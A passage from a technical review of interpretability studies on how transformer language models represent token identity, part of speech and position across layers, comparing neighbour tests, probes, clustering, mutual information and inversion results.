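| BERT, original | 54.9% | 47.8% |
| BERT, mapped | 68.1% | 65.2% |

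Agreement fell by about 7 points in the original spaces and by about 3 in the mapped ones. This supports their explanation that the original neighbours often matched in function because they were the same word.

### Splitting the variance into word, class and combination

Houghton and colleagues used words that occur in both classes, which breaks the link between word and class from the start. In addition to the 78 noun-verb forms already described, they studied 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. Each word had at least 10 occurrences in each class. They split each word's average state in each class into four parts:

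$$M_{i,c}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_c+\gamma_{i,c}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is what word $i$ has in both classes, $\beta_c$ is what class $c$ has for all words, and the interaction $\gamma_{i,c}$ is the rest. An example with one dimension shows the calculation:

| | Noun | Verb | Word mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| play | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| work | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Class mean | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The word effect is −2 for "play" and +2 for "work", and the class effect is −3 for nouns and +3 for verbs. Together they predict 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 for "play" as a noun, but the actual value is 1, so the interaction is +1. The interaction is +1 or −1 in the other cells because changing from noun to verb moves "play" by 4 and "work" by 8. The squared effects are 4, 9 and 1, so the word accounts for 29% of the variation among the averages, the class for 64% and the interaction for 7%.

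With only 15 to 19 occurrences of a typical word in each class, random differences in context could look like an interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore randomly split the occurrences in half, ran the calculation on each half and multiplied the two estimates of each effect. Errors that differ between the halves cancel on average, while a real effect remains. They repeated the split 200 times to get an interval for each share. In artificial data without an interaction, the interval for the interaction's share wrongly excluded zero about 5% of the time, as intended.

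The table gives the shares at the deepest layer. (They come from a single run, so they differ slightly from the values in the section on distance.)

| Model | Noun or verb: word | Class | Interaction | Subject or object: word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 0.832 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.903 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| BabyLM 350M | 0.810 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0.890 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
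| BabyLM 1.3B | 0.843 | 0.049 | 0.108 | 0.894 | 0.039 | 0.067 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.688 | 0.077 | 0.235 | 0.828 | 0.078 | 0.094 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.656 | 0.095 | 0.248 | 0.838 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.670 | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.828 | 0.078 | 0.094 |

The word has by far the largest share in every model. At the starting layer, the interaction is below 0.01 everywhere, because the model has not yet used any context. Both the interaction and the class effect grow with depth. The interaction for nouns and verbs is about twice as large in Pythia as in BabyLM, and model size makes little difference within either family. Pythia trained on about 100 times as many tokens, but the families also differ in design and in the kind of text they trained on, so the amount of training may not be the cause.

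These shares leave out most of what varies between individual states. In Pythia 1.4B, the word accounts for 18.8% of the total variance in the noun-verb test, the class for 2.4% and the interaction for 6.8%. The other 72% depends on the particular context. If all words and both classes were equally common, these figures would imply the following average squared distances, with 100 for a random pair:

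| | Same part of speech | Different part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 72 | 90 |
| Different words | 98 | 102 |

On average, then, "work" as a noun is closer to "work" as a verb than to another noun. Part of speech makes a difference of 18 points within a word but only about 5 points between words. A neighbour test that holds the word fixed would detect both the class effect and the interaction, whereas a test on different words would mostly detect the class effect. The two tests could therefore give quite different impressions of how much part of speech matters. These figures are averages, though, and neighbour lists depend on the closest pairs.

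The interaction also contains information about class. Houghton and colleagues removed the direction that all words share, then trained classifiers to separate each word's noun and verb uses. In the largest models, accuracy was 0.90 for BabyLM and 0.94 for Pythia, compared with about 0.50 when the labels were shuffled. The small class share in the table therefore understates how much the states reflect part of speech.

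Part of the interaction could come from the words before the target, since nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to". A linear prediction from the preceding token's state explained 8–21% of the interaction at the deepest layer. The rest requires some processing that depends on the word itself, but that processing need not involve knowledge about the word. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had purely separate effects, and nonlinear networks still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs. The interaction was small, with a median share below 0.006 in the widest networks, so this result explains why an interaction exists better than it explains its size in Pythia.

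The ranking of class and interaction also depends on where one measures. In the three BabyLM models, the class share for nouns and verbs roughly doubles, from 0.05–0.07 to 0.12–0.15, when the same calculation uses the scores the model gives to possible next words. The class share then exceeds the interaction in all three models.

A different choice of label changes the ranking too. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) grouped hidden states near the top of 14 decoders by the token that came next in the text, then used a clustering algorithm to sort those tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token. Differences between tokens in the same category accounted for 4–13%, and differences between categories for 4–12%.

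The boundary between the last two shares is partly arbitrary, because more and smaller categories would account for more of the differences between tokens. Clustering also finds groups in data that have none. Abrahao compared the categories with clusters from random points that had the same overall spread in each direction, and the structure in the real data was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as strong. This is a strict comparison, because real categories help create the spread that the random points copy. The small difference is still a good reason to check what the categories contain before treating a category share as evidence of grammatical classes.

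### One cluster, several labels

An analyst can also cluster the states before choosing a property, then look for labels that fit the clusters. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) divided about 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 clusters at each layer of BERT. A cluster matched a label if at least 90% of its tokens had that label. At the last layer, 30% of clusters matched a part of speech, 23% a pattern of capitalisation, 8.7% a CCG supertag and 3.5% the first position in the sentence.

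These percentages don't show which property matters most. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the matches rose from 30% to 50%, although the clusters hadn't changed. A cluster can also count towards several percentages. For instance, a group of footballers' first names at the start of sentences would match on capitalisation, part of speech and position.

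Word repetition can't explain the matches. Dalvi and colleagues left out words with more than 10 occurrences, so an average cluster of 210 tokens contains at least 21 different words. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a random cluster of that size would almost never reach 90% unless nearly all tokens had the label. They also left out determiners, prepositions and other closed classes, so the result doesn't cover function words. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) applied the same 90% rule and reports that its results don't depend on the number of clusters.

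Shared letter sequences were most common in the starting embeddings and declined from there, while parts of speech and supertags matched mainly in the middle and upper layers. First position matched only near the top, even though BERT adds a position vector in the embeddings. Dalvi and colleagues found this unexpected. A possible explanation is that the position vector separates all positions a little, but sentence openers cluster only if their shared position outweighs the differences between the words.

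Three annotators also examined 279 clusters from the last layer by hand and found 243 of them meaningful. Of the 174 labels they created, 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic. For example, they found separate clusters for decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money, but the automatic method labelled both as cardinal numbers. Part of speech can therefore match many clusters without being the property that separates them.

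### One category, many features

Sparse autoencoders show in more detail how a category can be divided. These networks rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, applied one with 131,072 features to layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B, using a hand-annotated English corpus with 17 parts of speech. For each part of speech, they trained a classifier, ranked the features by their weight, and counted how many of the top features were needed for 95% of the tokens in that class to activate at least one.

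Every class depended on multiple features, with prepositions needing 16, nouns 34 and proper nouns 60. Together the groups contained 498 different features, and a classifier restricted to these was about as accurate (0.87–0.89) as one with access to every feature (0.88).

The groups are far from exclusive. On simple test sentences, they detected 94% of the parts of speech present, but only 19% of their detections were correct. The 95% rule makes this likely, because a feature that is active on many kinds of word easily covers a class. The 498 features are therefore sufficient for classification, but most are probably not specific to one part of speech.

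Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity plays a minor role, because accuracy fell to 0.54 when they gave each word type a random part of speech. But another of their controls suggests that it plays a larger one. A classifier given only the starting embeddings, which contain no context, reached 0.88, the same as one given the autoencoder's features from layer 30. The original hidden states at that layer reached 0.92. The embedding result is a better baseline than the random-label result, which doesn't account for the tendency of words in the same class to have similar embeddings.

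If a class consists of several separate groups, its neighbour agreement depends strongly on $k$. Suppose the 30 nouns in the invented pool form three groups of ten words, and each group is no closer to the other nouns than to the verbs. With $k=100$, all of a noun's neighbours are nouns. With $k=20{,}000$, half the neighbours come from the noun's own group and the rest are random, so agreement falls to 0.61, even though the pool contains enough nouns to fill every list. An analyst who used only the smaller value would conclude that part of speech organises the space, when the organising property is whatever distinguishes the three groups.

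## What neighbour results say about information flow

A neighbour count describes how states are arranged at one layer. Voita and colleagues used their counts to support a broader claim, that the training objective determines which information a token's state loses and gains across layers. Part of that claim is well supported, because their three models behave very differently after training on the same text. The inference that states have lost information about a property because their neighbours no longer share it is weak.

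### Two uses of one state

A transformer uses a token's hidden state to make a prediction at that token's position and, through attention, to build the hidden states of other tokens. In "the keys on the table are", a language model uses the state of "keys" to predict "on". Three words later, at "table", it needs information from "keys" again to predict "are" rather than "is".

The balance between these uses depends on the layer and the objective. At the top layer of an LM or MLM, each state is used only for its own token's prediction, whereas the decoder still uses every state at the top of an MT encoder. Voita and colleagues therefore expected the LM to lose more information about its input than the MT encoder, and the neighbour curves suggest that it does.

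### The information bottleneck

This account is based on the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999. The method uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Suppose a token is equally likely to be "is" or "was", so the uncertainty is one bit. If the token's state falls into one of two equally large groups, one with 80% "is" and the other with 80% "was", knowing the group reduces that uncertainty by 0.28 bits.

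The method looks for a compressed version $T$ of an input $X$ that preserves information about an output $Y$:

$$\max_T\; I(T;Y)-\lambda\, I(T;X)$$

$\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping information about the input. Tishby and Zaslavsky argued in 2015 that the layers of a neural network move towards this optimum. However, the usual training losses for LM, MLM and MT contain no such penalty, so they don't by themselves force the model to discard information that is useless for the objective.

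A whole layer can never regain information about the input. If $H_\ell$ stands for all the states at layer $\ell$, the model computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ alone, so

$$I(X;H_{\ell+1})\le I(X;H_\ell)$$

A single token's state has no such limit, because attention can bring in information from other tokens. Suppose an encoder processes "yesterday it was cold" and the state of "was" loses its tense at layer 2. A later layer could restore the tense from another token's state, if the tense was copied there at layer 1, or from "yesterday", which implies the past tense. *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* explains the MLM's late recovery of token identity in this way.

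In a decoder, a state that loses its token's identity has fewer ways to recover it. Earlier tokens' states can't depend on the current token, so they can't hold a copy of its identity. If the state of "was" no longer differs from that of "is", later layers can restore the difference only to the extent that the preceding words predict it.

### Checking the curves with mutual information

Voita and colleagues compared their neighbour curves with estimates of mutual information. They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and used k-means clustering to group the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They then replaced each state with its cluster number and calculated the mutual information between clusters and tokens.

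With unmasked text, the estimates for all three models have the same shapes as the neighbour curves for token identity. The MLM's recovery takes place in the top two of its six layers.

They also estimated the information about the token that the LM or MLM has to predict. For the MLM, they used only positions where a random token had replaced the original. If "Tuesday" replaced "table", for example, the state loses information about "Tuesday" and gains information about "table" with depth. The late recovery in unmasked text is therefore best understood as prediction. There, the input token is also the token to predict, so a state that moves towards the prediction also appears to regain its input.

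The heights of these curves are unreliable. With 1,000 tokens and 10,000 clusters, there are 10 million possible combinations, and the sample averages only half an occurrence of each. Even if all tokens and clusters were equally frequent and unrelated, the estimate would be about 1.5 bits instead of zero. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that estimating mutual information from finite samples is difficult, and relied on other methods for the rest of their analysis.

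A more basic problem is that k-means groups states by distance, so it can miss the same information as a neighbour test. Six states in two dimensions show how:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | (0, 1) | (10, 1) | (20, 1) |
| was | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | (20, 0) |

Every state's nearest neighbour is a state for the other word, so agreement is 0%, compared with 40% by chance. K-means with three clusters pairs the states by context, which puts one "is" and one "was" in each cluster and gives an estimate of 0 bits. Yet the second coordinate identifies the word perfectly.

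Now suppose the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 20. Every nearest neighbour is then the same word, the three clusters separate "is" from "was", and the estimate rises to 1 bit. No information has entered the states. A fall in both measures can therefore occur without any loss, and a later rise doesn't prove that information came back from other tokens. (The masked tokens in the plots of "is", "are", "was" and "were" are stronger evidence, since their starting vectors contained nothing about the word.)

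The agreement between the two methods still makes it unlikely that the shapes of the curves result from the details of the neighbour test. The clustering used ten times as many word types as that test, did not use pools of similar words, and grouped about 500 states at a time. However, a change of scale could look like a loss of information in both methods.

### Canonical correlation between layers and objectives

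Canonical correlation analysis is less sensitive to scale. It compares the states of the same tokens at two layers or in two models. It finds one direction in each space so that the tokens' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further directions. Voita and colleagues used a projection-weighted version, which takes a weighted average of the correlations, with more weight on directions that account for more of the states. The score is 1 if one set of states is a linear transformation of the other, so multiplying the second coordinate in the example by 20 would leave the score at 1.

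Voita and colleagues compared the hidden states of models trained for machine translation (MT), language modelling (LM) and masked language modelling (MLM), using the tokens of 5,000 sentences. Changing the training objective altered the states much more than retraining with different random starting values. The MT and MLM states were closer to each other than either was to the LM states. In the MT encoder, the change from one layer to the next shrank steadily towards the top, while the LM and MLM showed no steady decline. Voita and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the LM and MLM go through distinct phases and discard information between phases.

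These results are good evidence that the three models process text differently, but they don't show what changed. A layer could lower the score by adding new information, removing old information or rearranging it nonlinearly. Voita and colleagues point out that MT and MLM could be similar because both objectives focus on the current token or because both models can draw on the whole sentence. The comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of access to later words.

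### Recovering tokens that neighbours no longer reveal

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues tested whether token identity survives when a hidden state moves away from its starting vector. They ran BERT on 408 sentence pairs totalling 21,723 tokens. For each hidden state, they found the nearest starting vector among the tokens of the same text and counted how often it belonged to the same token. They did this with the original hidden states, then again after a learned map had transformed them to resemble the starting vectors. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so chance accuracy was about 1.7%.

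| Lookup | Layer tested | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 1–4 | States stay close to their starting vectors |
| No map | 5–12 | Steady decline |
| Linear map, trained on layer 12, cosine | 12 | 93% |
| Linear map, trained on layer 1, cosine | 11 and 12 | Below 70% |
| Nonlinear map, trained on layer 11, Euclidean | 11 | 82% |

At the last layer, a linear map is enough to recover nearly every token. Like the multiplication by 20 in the two-dimensional example, the map enlarges the differences that identify the token and shrinks the others. The map trained on layer 1 works much less well at the last layer, so how BERT represents token identity changes with depth.

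This test is easier than the neighbour test of Voita and colleagues, because the map only has to pick a token from the same text, whereas their test requires separating "is" from "are" and "was". The starting vectors also contain position, which can help the map find the right token. Many of the texts are pairs of similar sentences that repeat the same words, so a map that recovered only the word would often have to guess between two copies. The 93% therefore probably reflects position as well as word type.

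*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) describes a stricter test, in which BERT's own output layer was used to identify the input token from the whole vocabulary. It was right more than 80% of the time at the intermediate layers of most models, with BERT-large as an exception. A state can still move away from its word's embedding. In an example from *Continual Learning with Global Alignment* (2022), "prepare" ranked first among the vocabulary embeddings closest to BERT's state for that word at layer 1, second at layer 6 and tenth at layer 12.

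Brunner and colleagues also measured how sensitive each hidden state is to each starting vector. For the state $e_j^\ell$ of token $j$ at layer $\ell$, the share of input token $i$ is

$$c_{i,j}^{\ell}=\frac{\|\partial e_j^{\ell}/\partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^{\ell}/\partial x_k\|}$$

A starting vector has a large share in a state if a small change to the vector would change the state a lot. The median share of a token's own starting vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. If all tokens had equal shares, each would have about 1.7%, so even at the top layer a token's state depends on its own starting vector about six times as much as on an average token's. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share in 30% of states. A state can therefore depend mostly on its context and still identify its token.

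### Can a decoder lose its input at all?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different texts almost never lead a decoder to exactly the same final-token state. The distance between two such states is a smooth function of the model's parameters, and a function of this kind is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly small set of parameter values. It isn't zero everywhere, because for any two different texts one can construct parameters that separate their states. Random starting values therefore fall outside the small set with probability one, and the proof shows that gradient descent never moves a model into it.

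They also compared 100,000 texts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no two identical states at any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

A stored set of hidden states can therefore reveal the text. Nikolaou and colleagues recover it from left to right by trying candidate tokens at each position until the model reproduces the stored state. On 100 texts of 20 tokens, this method recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on the last layer of the same model and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token texts exactly. When the search was narrower, it failed mostly on frequent function words whose embeddings have many close neighbours.

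The claim that "the LM loses the token" is therefore literally wrong for a typical decoder. The proof doesn't cover encoders such as BERT, and it doesn't strictly cover the LM of Voita and colleagues, because it assumes smooth activation functions and the original transformer design uses ReLU, which isn't smooth at zero. But there is no reason to think the fall in the LM's neighbour agreement means its top states no longer determine their tokens.

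Recovering a token by this kind of search also requires much less of the hidden states than finding it by distance. The search uses the model's parameters and the states at every position, and it tests each candidate with the preceding words already known. It would still succeed if the difference between "is" and "was" pointed in a new direction in every context. A linear map would fail in that case, because it has to find the difference in the same directions everywhere. For nearest neighbours to identify the token, the difference must also be large compared with everything else that varies.

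### Readability and distance in newer decoders

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to pick the current token out of the whole vocabulary, using the hidden states of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end. Voita and colleagues found only a steady fall in information about the current token in their language model, but that model had six layers and they used a different measure.

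The partial recovery in Llama can't come from copying the lost token back from earlier positions, because Llama is a decoder. Any recovered information that the preceding words don't predict must have been in the middle-layer states, in a form that the linear probe couldn't decode.

Rizwan and colleagues also compared distances between whole sentences. Each test had an original sentence, a paraphrase and a third sentence that shared many words with the original but meant something else. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third sentence. The failure rate was highest at about the depth where the probes did worst, so shared words evidently still influenced distances where individual tokens were hardest to read. They represented each sentence by the average over all its tokens or by the last token's state, so this isn't a neighbour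 test of single tokens, but it suggests that distances can reflect token information that probes struggle to read, as well as the reverse.

Averages over all tokens can also hide differences between kinds of token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word split into several pieces, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. They suggest that the model replaces the separate pieces with a representation of the whole name or word. They call the effect erasure, although a probe can only show that the pieces are no longer linearly readable in the usual way. A study that scores split words by their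 last piece could therefore find that information about token identity drops much earlier than in a study that uses only whole-word tokens.

### Information the model may not use

A successful probe has the opposite weakness, because it may find information that the model never uses. The linear map of Brunner and colleagues, which has about 590,000 parameters, shows that some combination of BERT's 768 dimensions identifies the token, but not that any later layer computes this combination. In the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate might not affect any prediction.

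To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change that property inside the model and observe the output. For token identity, they could take the state of "is" at some layer, move it along the direction that separates "is" from "was", and run the remaining layers. A change in the prediction at the same position would show that the model uses the difference for that prediction, and a change at later positions would show that attention passes the difference on. As a control, they could move the state equally far in a random direction, since any large enough change will disturb the model.

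Voita and colleagues blocked attention to one token at one layer and measured how much the states of the other tokens changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones, most extremely in the first MT layer and throughout the LM. When they retrained these two models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared, which suggests that it came from training and that the tasks don't require it. The experiment shows how information moves between states but not whether that information affects the output.

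Replacing a word in the input has a similar limitation, because it changes every layer at once and so can't isolate how the model uses a state at one particular layer. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) describes how the effects of small replacements spread through BERT's layers and vary more between cases in deeper layers.

Timkey and van Schijndel's experiment, described in the section on distance, is closer to what is needed because they changed the states themselves and measured the predictions. Their result also means that the problem isn't specific to probes, since neighbours can also depend on dimensions that hardly affect the output.

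### Neurons that suppress the current token

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) found a possible mechanism for the LM's declining neighbour agreement. They studied the feed-forward neurons of OPT, a family of decoders with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. When active, each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the token's state.

Some neurons in the first half of the models are token detectors. A neuron counted as a token detector if it responded to at most five tokens, was active at least 95% of the time when one of them occurred, and had at least 95% of its activations on those tokens. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as its capitalised and lower-case forms.

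The researchers then compared the vector each neuron adds with the vocabulary's token vectors. The vectors of these detectors promote likely next tokens and, in more than 80% of cases, also point away from the tokens that activate the neuron. These neurons appear to remove information about the current token, whereas the usual view had been that later additions gradually obscure it.

Even this kind of removal doesn't have to destroy information. Suppose the state of a word is its embedding $e$ plus a context vector $c$, and a neuron subtracts $0.9e$. The remaining state is $0.1e+c$, so the distance between two words in the same context shrinks to a tenth of its original value. Neighbour agreement on token identity would probably drop, but a linear probe could still identify the word if other variation didn't obscure the difference. The neuron's activation also depends on the token, so the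 vector it adds carries information about which token was there.

Suppression may also help prediction directly. A word rarely follows itself, so lowering its score helps a model predict the next word even if the model doesn't need to discard the current one. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis inferred what the neurons do from their weights and activations. Switching these neurons off and repeating the neighbour test would show whether they cause the decline in token identity, and measuring the model's predictions in the same run would show whether removing that information helps prediction.

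They also found neurons that respond to position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons are active in alternating ranges of positions that together cover the whole input. Models with 6.7 billion or more parameters have no neurons with this pattern and encode absolute position less precisely.

These position neurons become less common in the first third of the layers, then reappear later with weaker patterns. This fits the general decline in position that Voita and colleagues found in their LM, but the OPT models also seem to compute position again at later layers. A 125-million-parameter model that the researchers trained without position encoding also developed position neurons, though none had the alternating pattern. The results come from one family of ReLU models, but the paper cites a 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues that confirmed token suppression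 and position neurons in other models.

### Do these patterns explain the success of masked pretraining?

In 2019, models pretrained with MLM, such as BERT, outperformed pretrained LMs on many language-understanding tasks. Voita and colleagues hypothesised from their curves that this is because the LM discards information about the current token and its past and cannot see the future, so its states represent none of these well. The MLM can use context on both sides and retains the current token. They did not test their models on any downstream task.

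The claim about access is convincing, because a decoder's states can't reflect later words, whatever its training objective. This is a handicap in tasks such as labelling each word. But it comes from restricting attention to earlier tokens, and would remain even if the LM kept everything about its input.

The claim about discarded information is weaker. Pretraining is usually followed by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters for a new task and can enlarge a difference that is small in the original states, as the map of Brunner and colleagues does. Low neighbour agreement therefore needn't be a disadvantage. It matters more when someone uses the distances without further training, for example to search for similar texts.

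The explanation also concerns the top layer, but an analyst can use a different one. Rizwan and colleagues tested sentence representations from every layer on a standard collection of embedding tasks. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, but not always from the final one. Part of an LM's disadvantage may therefore come from using the layer most specialised for predicting the next word.

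Two embedding models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Gemma 3, show how far decoders can be adapted. Both base models were pretrained on next-token prediction, and further training taught them to place texts with similar meanings close together. The Gemma 3 version also replaces the decoder's restricted attention with full attention. If next-token pretraining had removed the information needed for such tasks, the further training would have had little of it to use. Comparing these models with BERT doesn't show that next-token pretraining is as good as MLM pretraining, because they are far larger and were trained on different data.

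Translation gives another reason to doubt the reasoning of Voita and colleagues, which implies that the MT encoder should make a good pretrained model too. In the neighbour tests, it kept position best and lost less token identity than the LM, and it can draw on the whole sentence. Yet Zhang and Bowman found that language modelling taught recurrent networks more syntax than translation did, so preserving more of the input evidently doesn't guarantee more useful states.

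A direct test would train models of the same size on the same text, varying the objective separately from access to later words. Masked prediction also works when attention is restricted to earlier tokens, so a third model could combine the MLM's objective with the LM's attention. Comparing all three on new tasks, with and without fine-tuning, would show how much of the MLM's advantage comes from its objective and how much from access to later words.
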